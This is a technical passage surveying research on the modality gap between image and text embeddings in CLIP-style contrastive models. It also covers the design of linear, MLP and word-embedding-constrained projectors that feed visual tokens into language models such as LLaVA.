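To test how much separate starting cones matter, Liang and colleagues trained CLIP on MS-COCO from two starting points, with τ fixed at 0.01. From an ordinary start, the distance between the image and text means grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other start, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the distance to 0.04, and training then increased it to 0.75. A gap can therefore arise without separate starting cones, but they make the final gap considerably larger.

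### Two encoders that start out identical

Even in the rotated version, one encoder processed images and the other text. Mager and colleagues removed this difference as well by using two small image encoders with the same architecture and initial weights, so at the start both produced the same embedding for any given image. Each training pair was two copies of one handwritten digit, each independently rotated, cropped and blurred with noise. "Modality" here means only which encoder produced the embedding.

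At τ = 0.01, the two encoders' embeddings separated almost immediately. By the end, their means were 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier identified which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy. The distance fell steadily at higher temperatures, reaching 0.07 at τ = 0.09, and then stayed about the same up to τ = 1. Around τ = 0.09, the classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply to about 50%, which is chance.

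This is the strongest evidence in the debate, because it shows that the gap can arise without separate cones, text or uninformative captions. The remaining candidate causes are a contrastive loss at low temperature and two encoders whose weights can change independently. If both copies went through one shared encoder, any change to its weights would move both sets of embeddings.

Temperature has a similar effect on real images and captions. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1. The gap shrank with each increase, and at 0.1 and above it was much smaller or gone.

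An earlier experiment with two image encoders had a less clear result. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself. They initialised the encoders differently but moved one set of embeddings onto the other before training, then trained until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' embeddings apart rose from 50% to 100%, but the means of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, less than a tenth of the distance in CLIP.

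The distance is probably small partly because identical images leave no lasting errors, whereas two distorted copies of a digit are sometimes hard to match. The two experiments also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

Fahim and colleagues also trained a CLIP model with only three embedding dimensions on 1,000 images and captions, and this time the gap closed. The two clusters stretched into arcs, merged into rings and finally spread over the whole sphere. A gap uses up roughly one dimension, a small loss out of 512 but a large one out of three.

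### Why the gap persists once pairs match

Errors become rarer as training goes on, so they cannot be the only thing that holds the gap open. Chowers and colleagues prove two theorems about what gradient descent does to a gap that already exists. They treat the embeddings as points that training moves directly, and write the loss in terms of squared distances. Up to a constant factor, the force on caption i is

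$$F_i = (x_i - y_i) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left[Q^x(k,i) + Q^y(k,i)\right](x_k - y_i)$$

$Q^x(k,i)$ is the probability that the softmax assigns to caption i when the query is image k, and $Q^y(k,i)$ is the probability it assigns to image k when the query is caption i. The first term pulls the caption towards its own image, and the sum pushes it away from images in general.

The first theorem assumes two tight clusters that are far apart. The vector from any caption to any image is then almost the same, namely $\mu_I - \mu_T$, and the force simplifies to

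$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{2}(1 - S_i)(\mu_I - \mu_T), \qquad S_i = \sum_k Q^x(k,i)$$

The total probability that caption i receives from all the images, $S_i$, averages exactly 1 over the captions. Captions slightly nearer the images get more than 1 and move away from them, while captions slightly farther away get less than 1 and move closer. This flattens the caption cluster along the gap, but the movements average to zero, so the cluster's centre stays where it is.

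The second theorem applies once the clusters are flat. Suppose that along some direction every image has coordinate a and every caption has coordinate b. The force on a caption in that direction is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - S_i)(a - b)$. If every $S_i$ equals 1, and the same holds for the images, there is no force in that direction. Training still aligns the pairs in all other directions, and ends with the same vector separating every image from its caption.

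The assumptions are only partly realistic. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, embeddings from the same modality lay much closer to each other than to those from the other modality, as the first theorem requires. But in simulations, $S_i$ comes close to 1 only late in training, whereas the second theorem requires it to equal 1 at every later step. The force above also leaves out the scaling of embeddings to length 1.

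That scaling leaves a weak pull towards closing the gap. On a sphere, a smaller γ makes more room for the content part, which sharpens the similarities. Yaras and colleagues calculate how weak the pull becomes if the model also learns its temperature. From starting values $\tau_0$ and $\gamma_0$, the temperature and the gap then fall together:

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{(\gamma_0^2-\gamma^2)/4}\,\sqrt{\gamma/\gamma_0}$$

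As γ falls from 0.6 to 0.15, the temperature thus falls too, for example from 0.07 to 0.038. Even this small drop in temperature reduces the loss on correctly matched pairs nearly to zero, along with the gradient that closes the gap. If the loss is simplified to $e^{-(1-\gamma^2)/\tau}$, the gap closes more than ten million times more slowly at the end of this change than at the start.

Yaras and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks at best in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$, where t is training time. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps would lower this bound by only 36%. The proof assumes the simplified geometry above and a fixed minimum margin between right and wrong pairs. When they trained CLIP on 2,048 MS-COCO pairs, the gap followed the predicted curve from about the hundredth step, even though many pairs were still mismatched.

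Keeping the temperature high should therefore let the gap shrink, and it did when Yaras and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on MS-COCO. The final gap was 0.294 with a learned temperature, and 0.122, 0.033 and 0.019 with temperatures fixed at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10.

### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main cause of the gap is in the data. A photograph may show a dog, a red sofa, a window and a lamp, while its caption mentions only the dog. The image doesn't determine which details the caption will include, so even a perfect encoder couldn't predict the caption's embedding exactly. The paper calls this an information imbalance, and argues that a model that can't align the pairs any better lowers its loss by making all images and texts less similar.

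They tested this on synthetic images of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. The images stayed the same while the captions listed either all of these properties or only some. They also trained CLIP models with altered captions on CC12M, a collection of images and captions from the web. They concluded from both experiments that the imbalance drives the gap, and that the gap is a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty about the right match. Like Liang and colleagues, they also found that a gap emerged when the two encoders started without one.

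The role of uncertainty fits the temperature account well. If several captions suit an image equally, a confident prediction will often be wrong, and a gap makes the model's predictions less confident. The claim that imbalance is the main cause is harder to defend, because a large gap still appeared in Mager and colleagues' experiment, where neither copy of a digit systematically contained more information than the other. Each copy did contain random distortions that the other lacked, so some uncertainty about matches remained. Sparse captions are probably one of several sources of this uncertainty.

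Chowers and colleagues object that imbalance alone doesn't produce a gap. In their example, two images share one caption, and the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so an ambiguous caption doesn't always make a gap optimal. But the example has no competing caption and no image that the model could match wrongly, so it omits the errors that make a gap useful in larger batches.

### Adding wrong answers of the same kind

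InfoNCE compares an image only with captions, so the distance between the two clusters barely affects the loss. Mager and colleagues' alternative, xNCE, swaps the image and text embeddings in a fraction r of the pairs before computing the similarities, so some of the wrong candidates for an image are other images. In the two-coordinate example, an image's similarity to an unrelated image is 0.36, but its similarity to the right caption is only 0.28. At τ = 0.01, one such candidate raises the loss for that image to about 8. One of Yaras and colleagues' methods for reducing the gap uses the same kind of swap.

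In the digit experiment at τ = 0.01, xNCE reduced the distance from 0.75 to 0.09. It also lowered a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the digit from the embedding, from 92.2% to 88.1%.

Mager and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on MS-COCO with several losses. Regularised InfoNCE, from Fahim and colleagues, adds terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings over the sphere. The retrieval column below shows the share of images whose correct caption ranked first.

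| Loss | Distance between means | Image or text? (classifier accuracy) | Retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Regularised InfoNCE | 0.12–0.15 | 80–83% | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, r = 0.01 | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, r = 0.05 | 0.08 | 61.0% | 75.7% | 50.7% |
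| xNCE, r = 0.50 | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of the pairs closed most of the gap and left retrieval unchanged. It also improved accuracy on all four classification benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Swapping more pairs closed the gap further, but ImageNet accuracy fell below that of ordinary InfoNCE. The smaller gap therefore does not explain the improvement, or at least not all of it.

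The gains may also partly reflect slower forgetting. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) report in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that a CLIP model with coarser image patches scored 63.3% on ImageNet without fine-tuning. Every model in the table scored well below that, so fine-tuning on MS-COCO seems to have damaged their general knowledge, and xNCE with r = 0.01 may have damaged it less. Mager and colleagues leave training from scratch with xNCE to future work.

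Raising the temperature closed the gap most completely but did by far the most harm to retrieval and classification. According to *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026), a low temperature concentrates the penalty on the wrong candidates most similar to the query, which helps a model tell individual items apart, whereas a high temperature spreads the penalty over all candidates and favours clusters of related items. Mager and colleagues' results fit this account. When they used a temperature of 0.70, a linear classifier identified the objects in an image from its embedding with a mean average precision of 70 out of 100, against 18 for ordinary InfoNCE.

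Two of these results conflict with earlier ones. Yaras and colleagues found that retrieval improved as the gap shrank, including in models with higher temperatures. But they trained small models from scratch, and their fixed temperatures went up to 0.10, not 0.70. Fahim and colleagues found that their regularised loss improved classification, but Mager and colleagues found that it did worse than InfoNCE on all four benchmarks. Fahim and colleagues had replaced CLIP's final linear map with a smaller, untrained one, so their models had more to relearn during fine-tuning, and the extra loss terms may have helped them do so.

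### When a perfect solution must have a gap

Chowers and colleagues state that the contrastive loss is lowest when every image coincides with its caption. In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025), Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues prove that some solutions with zero loss must keep images and texts apart. The two results hold under different conditions, so they do not contradict each other.

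Bangachev and colleagues study the loss of SigLIP, which judges each image-text pair separately instead of ranking candidates. With a scale t, which is 1/τ, and a bias b, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\log\left(1 + e^{-t\,x_i\cdot y_i + b}\right) + \sum_{i \neq j}\log\left(1 + e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_j - b}\right)$$

The ratio b/t works as a similarity threshold. If every matching pair is above it and every other pair is below it, the loss approaches zero as t grows. Since SigLIP learns both t and b, the threshold can be anywhere, so embeddings can meet this condition whether they are perfectly aligned or have a large gap.

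At a fixed temperature, the InfoNCE loss never reaches zero, and every increase in margin lowers it further. Yi and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited number of pairs, this loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. If training can lower the temperature without limit, any arrangement that ranks every pair correctly can bring the loss to zero, so aligning images with their captions no longer gives a lower loss.

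The sigmoid loss can favour a gap even at a fixed temperature. In *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024) show that the lowest-loss arrangement depends on the temperature, ranging from perfect alignment to all images at one point and all texts at the opposite point. The opposite-point arrangement gets all N matching pairs wrong, but it gets the N² − N mismatched pairs right. Their result covers cases with no more pairs than embedding dimensions.

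Bangachev and colleagues' theorem covers the more realistic case of many pairs in few dimensions. It assumes that

- there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions,
- every matching pair has a similarity above zero, and
- every mismatched pair has a similarity below zero.

A flat boundary through the origin can then separate all the images from all but at most d of the texts. SigLIP 2 has about 1,000 dimensions and about 10 billion training pairs, so the exceptions would be at most one text in ten million.

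Perfect alignment is impossible here. If each image coincided with its caption, the embeddings of different pairs would all have negative similarity to each other, meaning they are more than 90° apart. A plane can contain at most three such vectors, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1.

The proof that the two sides must separate uses a direction h that has positive similarity to every image and is a positive combination of at most d images, $h = \sum_k c_k x_k$. For the caption $y_j$ of any image outside that combination, every term of $h \cdot y_j = \sum_k c_k\,x_k \cdot y_j$ comes from a mismatched pair and is negative or zero. At least one term is negative, so the sum is negative and the caption is on the opposite side from the images.

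The theorem therefore depends on the sign condition. For example, aligned vectors with pairwise similarities of up to 0.3 can also reach zero loss with a threshold of 0.65, and high-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of them. The theorem doesn't apply to these vectors because the mismatched similarities are not negative.

Real models meet the condition only roughly. Bangachev and colleagues measured eight SigLIP models on ImageNet. The average similarity was between 0.095 and 0.138 for matching pairs and slightly below zero for mismatched pairs, but in every model at least 5% of mismatched pairs had a similarity above zero. All eight models still separated images from texts perfectly. CLIP is further from the condition. Yi and colleagues found an angle of 71° between its mean image and mean text embeddings on ImageNet, which makes the average similarity of an image and a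 text positive. So although the theorem shows that a gap can be unavoidable in a perfect solution, it doesn't explain CLIP's gap.

Yi and colleagues identify another condition under which even the best solution has a gap. If images must stay in one flat subspace and texts in a different one, the angle between their centres can't fall below the smallest angle allowed between the two subspaces. Confining each modality to a cone doesn't force a gap, because the cones can move until their centres coincide. Yi and colleagues found that neither images nor texts in CLIP used all the available dimensions. They consider this dimension collapse the true origin of the gap.

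Chowers and colleagues dispute this with two simulations. In one, the embeddings began with equal spread in every direction and still ended up with a gap. In the other, both sets began completely flat, but early training bent them and the gap closed. These results are compatible with those of Yi and colleagues, who assume that the embeddings can never leave their subspaces, whereas Chowers and colleagues let them move freely. Collapse forces a gap only if something keeps the embeddings collapsed, and the flattening in Chowers and colleagues' first theorem suggests that collapse may partly be an effect of the gap.

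### Sufficient and contributing causes

The experiment with identical encoders shows that a low-temperature InfoNCE loss is enough to create a large gap when two separate encoders have to match imperfect pairs. Raising the temperature there nearly removed the gap, so temperature is a cause. In simulations with freely moving points, separate starting cones are also enough to create a gap. In actual CLIP training, there is evidence only that they enlarge a gap that would form anyway.

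Mismatched pairs and sparse captions contribute to the gap by making errors harder to avoid. A learned temperature contributes later, because as it falls, it removes the pressure to close any gap that has formed. No experiment has yet measured how much each cause contributes to CLIP's gap of 0.82. The controlled tests used at most about 12 million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and the relative contributions may be different at that scale.

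## Linear and MLP projectors

The position of visual tokens at the language model's input depends on the projector, a module with relatively few weights. The causes of CLIP's modality gap therefore aren't enough to determine where those tokens lie in the language model.

### One matrix or two

The first LLaVA multiplied each patch vector by a single matrix:

$$p_i = W v_i + b$$

W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. The constant vector b is optional, and Liu and colleagues omit it from their formula. LLaVA-1.5 uses the two-layer MLP given earlier, $p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2$. For a 7-billion-parameter language model, the projectors have the following numbers of weights.

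| | Linear map | Two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix (1,024 × 4,096) | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
| Second matrix (4,096 × 4,096) | none | 16,777,216 |
| Constant vectors | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Total | about 4.2 million | about 21.0 million |

Even the MLP has only about 0.3% as many weights as the language model it feeds.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the second layer by changing only the projector in a 7-billion-parameter model. The score on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs, rose from 46.8 to 47.3. The score on MME, which uses yes/no questions, rose from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2, and the score on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.8. Adding one dataset of questions about images had raised the MME score from 809.6 to 1,197.0. The second layer therefore matters much less than the training data, and some of its gain could be chance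 variation between training runs.

### Where each map can send a patch

With a linear projector, each visual token is b plus a weighted sum of the 1,024 columns of W, with the numbers in $v_i$ as the weights. The visual tokens of all possible images therefore lie in one flat slice of the language model's space, with at most 1,024 of its 4,096 dimensions. If u is a direction perpendicular to every column of W, then

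$$u \cdot p_i = u \cdot b$$

for every patch of every image. There are at least 3,072 independent directions of this kind. Word embeddings can vary along all of them, but visual tokens can't.

A linear projector from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions can only produce vectors in a 1,024-dimensional subspace, which limits how closely visual tokens can match word embeddings. A random vector in the larger space has, on average, a quarter of its squared length in this subspace, so its cosine similarity to the nearest direction there is about 0.5. If word embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, a linear projector could not get much closer than that to a typical word. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, and training can tilt the subspace towards useful directions, so the practical limit is probably looser.

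An MLP also takes only 1,024 numbers as input, so its outputs form a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions. But the surface can bend, which lets it extend into all 4,096 dimensions. The simplest example maps one dimension to two. A linear map sends the inputs −1, 0 and 1 to three points on a straight line. The map $x \mapsto (\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ sends them to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the line becomes a right angle and two opposite inputs become perpendicular outputs. Replacing ReLU with GELU rounds the corner.

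The nonlinearity also changes what happens to features. Suppose the encoder represents "red" by adding a direction d to a patch vector. A linear projector then adds the same vector, $Wd$, to the visual token in every picture. With the MLP, a small step along d changes the token by approximately

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{GELU}'(W_1 v + b_1)\big)\,W_1 d$$

which depends on the rest of the patch vector v. "Red" can therefore take one direction on a car and another on a flower. This gives the model more flexibility, but a researcher can no longer find the language model's counterpart of an encoder feature with one matrix multiplication.

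### What happens in a training step

For the caption stage, in which only the projector learns, the original LLaVA used 595,000 image-caption pairs from a web collection. Each example combines an image with a randomly chosen request for a brief description, and the correct answer is the original caption. One training step then goes like this:

1. The frozen language model reads the visual tokens and the request, and assigns a probability to each token of the caption.
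2. The loss adds up the surprise at the caption's tokens, leaving out the request.
3. Backpropagation runs through the language model without changing it and gives, for each visual token, the gradient $g_i = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_i$, the direction in which moving that token would raise the loss fastest.
4. The projector's weights change so as to move the tokens against these gradients.

For a linear projector, the gradient for the matrix is $\sum_i g_i v_i^\top$. With plain gradient descent and a step size η, and leaving b aside, the visual token of patch j therefore moves by

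$$\Delta p_j = -\eta \sum_i (v_i \cdot v_j)\, g_i$$

Patches with similar vectors move together, in directions set by the language model's sensitivity. Word embeddings don't appear in this formula and can influence the result only indirectly. The frozen model learned to process vectors like them, so moving a visual token towards a suitable word may make the caption more likely. If the caption's probability doesn't depend on some direction u, then $u \cdot g_i = 0$, and the tokens keep the coordinates along u that the random starting weights gave them. A visual token can therefore stay far from every word without making the caption less likely.

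With 128 examples per step, the caption stage took about 4,650 steps. The instruction stage, which also trained the language model, used a learning rate a hundred times lower. The original LLaVA used 158,000 examples for the instruction stage. GPT-4 wrote these from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on eight graphics processors took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second. *Query-based Cross-Modal Projector Bolstering Mamba Multimodal LLM* (2026) applies the same two-stage scheme to a language model built on Mamba, an alternative to attention.

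A loss on text rewards only the visual details that help predict the text. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a caption about a group of people holding a large flag. It offers little reason to preserve the flag's colour or the number of people. To test whether this matters, they added a second term to the instruction stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(P(h_i),\, y_i\big)$$

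Here $h_i$ is the state at visual token i halfway through the language model, P is a small extra network, and $y_i$ is the matching patch vector from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. Benchmark scores improved by 9.4% on average. Directly supervising the visual tokens helps, even though it makes them resemble visual features rather than words. But the term acts inside the language model, so the improvement doesn't show that the projector discarded the missing details.

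### Joining frozen models with one matrix

The clearest evidence about what a linear projector can do comes from models in which only the projector is trained. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected several frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that was also kept frozen. They trained the linear map on captions and called the method LiMBeR.

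The encoders differed in how much language their training included. CLIP was trained on full captions, NF-ResNet50 on class labels such as "hippopotamus", and BEIT only to fill in hidden parts of images. The table reports caption quality on MS-COCO photographs (CIDEr-D, which rewards informative words that also occur in human captions), accuracy on questions about images after four worked examples, and the share of animal photographs whose caption named the right animal.

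| Encoder | Captions (CIDEr-D) | Questions | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned on class labels | 51.0 | not given | not given |
| NF-ResNet50 with random weights | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |

The random encoder's low caption score shows that the linear map can't produce good captions by itself. BEIT scored much higher even though it was trained without text, so a single linear map can pass some visual information into a language model trained only on text.

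When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a related one. Its wrong answers averaged 0.80, about the same as CLIP's and NF-ResNet50's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how close two words are in a hierarchy of meanings. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on broad visual properties but not the distinctions between word categories. Classifiers trained directly on BEIT's vectors also did worse at fine distinctions, so the encoder was at least partly responsible.

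Comparing the three encoders doesn't isolate the effect of language, because they also differ in architecture and in the number of vectors per image (144 for CLIP, 2 for NF-ResNet50 and 196 for BEIT). The fine-tuned BEIT is a better test because it has the same architecture as the original BEIT. Fine-tuning on class labels more than doubled its caption score.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence because a language model can guess many of the answers without seeing the image. GPT-J scored 37.0% with no image. Adding CLIP's visual tokens raised that score by only about three points, and adding BEIT's lowered it.

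Merullo and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that image encoders and language models organise concepts in similar ways, up to a linear map. That is one possible explanation, but the map's output then passes through every layer of GPT-J, and those layers are far from linear. To get good captions, the map only has to produce vectors that these layers can turn into the right words. The result doesn't show that the map sends CLIP's "dog" direction to the direction GPT-J uses for the word "dog".

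### What projection does to the encoder's vectors

A projector can also change how images relate to each other. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured this in three models by taking one vector for each whole image before and after the adapter. For an image x, they found its k nearest neighbours among the other images in both spaces and computed the share that stayed the same:

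$$R(x, k) = \frac{\lvert N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\rvert}{k}$$

On three sets of photographs, about half of each image's nearest neighbours stayed the same after projection in LLaVA and in Idefics2, which uses a resampler. LLaVA's highest overlap was 61.6%, measured with 100 neighbours per image. In Qwen2.5-VL, whose adapter merges every four adjacent patches with an MLP, almost 90% of the neighbours changed.

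To test whether this does harm, Li and colleagues searched a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species. The last two columns below show how often at least one of the five most similar photographs was of the right species.

| Model | Neighbours kept (k = 100) | Before the adapter | After the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

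Changed neighbours are not always a sign of damage. Retrieval scores fell by about a fifth in LLaVA and Idefics2, but they more than doubled in Qwen2.5-VL, where the neighbours changed most. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model, which made the vectors more meaningful after the adapter than before it.

A projector can change an image's nearest neighbour without losing information. For example, an image at (0, 0) is closer to one at (1, 0) than to one at (0, 2). A projector that triples the first coordinate moves the image at (1, 0) to (3, 0), so the image at (0, 2) becomes the nearest. Dividing the first coordinate by three restores the original positions. Similarly, any linear map from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions is reversible if its columns are linearly independent, even if it stretches some directions much more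 than others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they call information loss may be a change of representation.

Their other test measures information loss more directly. They trained a separate network to reconstruct each patch vector from the adapter's output, after scaling the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. On MS-COCO images, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. If these are averages per coordinate, as is usual, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. On that reading, the network could recover about 91% of the variation in LLaVA's patch vectors, but for Qwen2.5-VL it did no better than guessing the mean.

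The comparison between models is less reliable than the result for LLaVA. Li and colleagues used a three-layer MLP to reconstruct LLaVA's vectors and transformers for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237. Some of the higher error for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL may therefore come from the reconstruction networks, which they list among their limitations.

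Within LLaVA, patches that are hard to reconstruct may still cause mistakes. Li and colleagues used photographs taken by blind people, marked to show the region containing the answer to a question. LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error was higher in that region, but not when it was higher elsewhere. In one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered a question about the fifth number in a row of numbers, and several patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error.

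An image's reconstruction error was only weakly related to its caption score on MS-COCO, with a rank correlation of −0.08. Even this relation could arise because unusual images are harder both to reconstruct and to describe, without one causing the other. LLaVA's projector seems to keep most of the information in the patch vectors while changing which differences between them are large. How much this change matters depends on what information the language model can use.

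### Does the projector learn new domains?

Developers sometimes adapt a model to a specialised field by training only its projector, assuming it will learn to extract the relevant visual details. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with LLaVA-1.5 on four image classification tasks: leaf diseases (17 classes), textures (47), skin diseases (23) and disaster scenes (4).

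For each task they fine-tuned the model in two ways, updating the projector alone or together with the language model. They then averaged each image's visual tokens and trained a separate small classifier on these averages. The classifier's score measures how easily the classes can be read from the projector's output. The table compares this score with that of LLaVA's own answers. All values are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and range from 0 to 1.

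| Task | Classifier: original | Classifier: projector tuned | Classifier: both tuned | LLaVA: original | LLaVA: projector tuned | LLaVA: both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Textures | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Skin diseases | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Disaster scenes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

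In every case, fine-tuning improved LLaVA's answers while the classifier's score fell. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model, even when frozen, identifies the domain's visual attributes.

A small classifier could identify leaf diseases from the original LLaVA model's visual tokens with a score of 0.57, but LLaVA itself scored 0.11. The tokens already contained information about the diseases, but the language model was not using it because it lacked a way to map the tokens to the right label.

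The stronger claim, that the projector doesn't learn the domain, is less certain. When only the projector changes, it must be the source of the improvement in LLaVA's answers. It apparently learned to rearrange the image information into a form the frozen language model could use. The classifier may not have detected this because its only input is the average of all 576 tokens. If the tuned projector concentrates the signs of disease in a few tokens, the average becomes less informative, but the language model can still attend to those tokens.

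A projector trained alone may also learn only a narrow task. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, Santillana (2026) trained only the projector between a frozen encoder and a frozen Spanish-language model for cybersecurity. The model's accuracy at identifying the security tool in a screenshot rose from zero to 96% on 50 test items, which closely resembled the training images. On another benchmark, which tests reading values from screenshots, mean accuracy fell from 53% to 29%. In an earlier run that left five tools out of the training data, the model identified none of them. The projector seems to have learned a particular mapping from images to answers more than a general ability to read screens, although each result comes from a single run.

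### Projectors with constrained outputs

An ordinary projector can place visual tokens anywhere in its output range. Several designs restrict that range, on the theory that a language model handles vectors better if they resemble the text embeddings it usually receives.

The mildest restriction concerns scale. The first version of Santillana's model has a two-layer MLP followed by layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

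$$\mathrm{LN}(p) = \gamma \odot \frac{p - \bar{p}}{\sigma_p} + \beta$$

The vectors γ and β are learned and shared across all tokens. Santillana reasons that the language model had previously processed only word embeddings, and that visual tokens on a very different scale could dominate the first attention layer or have almost no effect in it.

Scale can matter in later layers too, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Adding an output of length 1 to a perpendicular state of length 1 turns the state by 45°. The same output would turn a state of length 10 by only about 6°, so an overlong visual token would pass through many layers almost unchanged. With normalisation, the projector can no longer use a token's overall length to mark some patches as more important. Normalisation also hardly restricts a token's direction, so normalised visual tokens can still lie far from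 all word embeddings.

A much stronger restriction is to build visual tokens out of word embeddings. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, compute a weight for every entry in the vocabulary and take the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(W_2\,\mathrm{LN}(W_1 v_i))\big), \qquad p_i = \sum_{k=1}^{V} a_{ik}\, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry k, and V is about 128,000. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so every visual token lies in the convex hull of the word embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. $W_2$ starts as a copy of the language model's output matrix, which turns its final states into word predictions.

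Masry and colleagues compared this design with three others, using the same training data and the same 3-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over nine benchmarks on documents, charts and tables, their projector scored 58.8. An MLP scored 53.1, a resampler 50.7, and Ovis, which averages the entries of a newly learned visual vocabulary, 54.7. When they added strong random noise to the encoder's output, the MLP's score fell to 27.5, while theirs fell only to 57.1.

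These differences are large, but they don't show that the convex hull is responsible. $W_2$ alone has about 390 million weights in this model, many times more than an MLP projector, and it starts from trained values. Masry and colleagues also trained the language model in all three stages, so it could adapt to each projector.

Geometry also gives a reason for doubt, because a visual token can lie inside the convex hull of the word embeddings and still resemble no word. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular unit vectors has a length of only 0.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each of them. During text training, the language model received single word embeddings, never averages of thousands of them.

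Whether this happens depends on how concentrated the weights are. Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all patches of 100 documents and found that no vocabulary entry averaged above 0.0118. They describe the distribution as dense, meaning spread over many entries. But the averages would also be low if each patch put all its weight on one entry and that entry varied across patches, so they don't measure how concentrated a single patch's weights are.

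The entries with the largest weights were mostly punctuation marks, and they came from patches of blank paper. The model used the embeddings of punctuation marks for a purpose that has little to do with punctuation, so the weights can't be assumed to describe the image.

The restriction may also bias the model towards familiar words when the content is unusual. In examples that Masry and colleagues picked to illustrate failures, their model read "Gorden" as "Garden" and "Llanengan" as "Llanongan". But overall, it restored partly covered text better than the MLP did, by 10 to 14 points.

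*LangBridge* (2025) also builds visual tokens from word embeddings. It starts from the observation that, with ordinary MLP projectors, the word embeddings most similar to a visual token tend to be related to what the patch shows. This observation concerns only how words rank by similarity, so a visual token can be closer to "dog" than to any other word and still be far from "dog".

### Grouping patches into word-like units

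Visual tokens also divide up content differently from words. A plain blue sky may take up 200 patches that carry much the same information, whereas a sentence would use one word. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, therefore group similar patches before projecting them. Their adapter is not strictly a projector, since it combines information from several patches.

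The method first counts, for each patch, how many other patches (its neighbours) have a cosine similarity to it above a threshold θ. It makes the patch with the most neighbours the centre of a group, then sets that patch and its neighbours aside. It repeats this with the remaining patches until none are left, then assigns every patch to its most similar centre. An attention step within each group merges the patches into one vector, and an MLP turns that vector into a visual token. An image with varied content gets more tokens than a simple one, and developers can change θ after training.

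| Adapter | Tokens per image | MMBench | VQA-v2 | GQA | MME | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's MLP | 576 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 62.0 | 1,510.7 | 58.2 |
| Grouping, θ = 0.75 | 136.5 on average | 66.7 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 1,457.6 | 57.7 |
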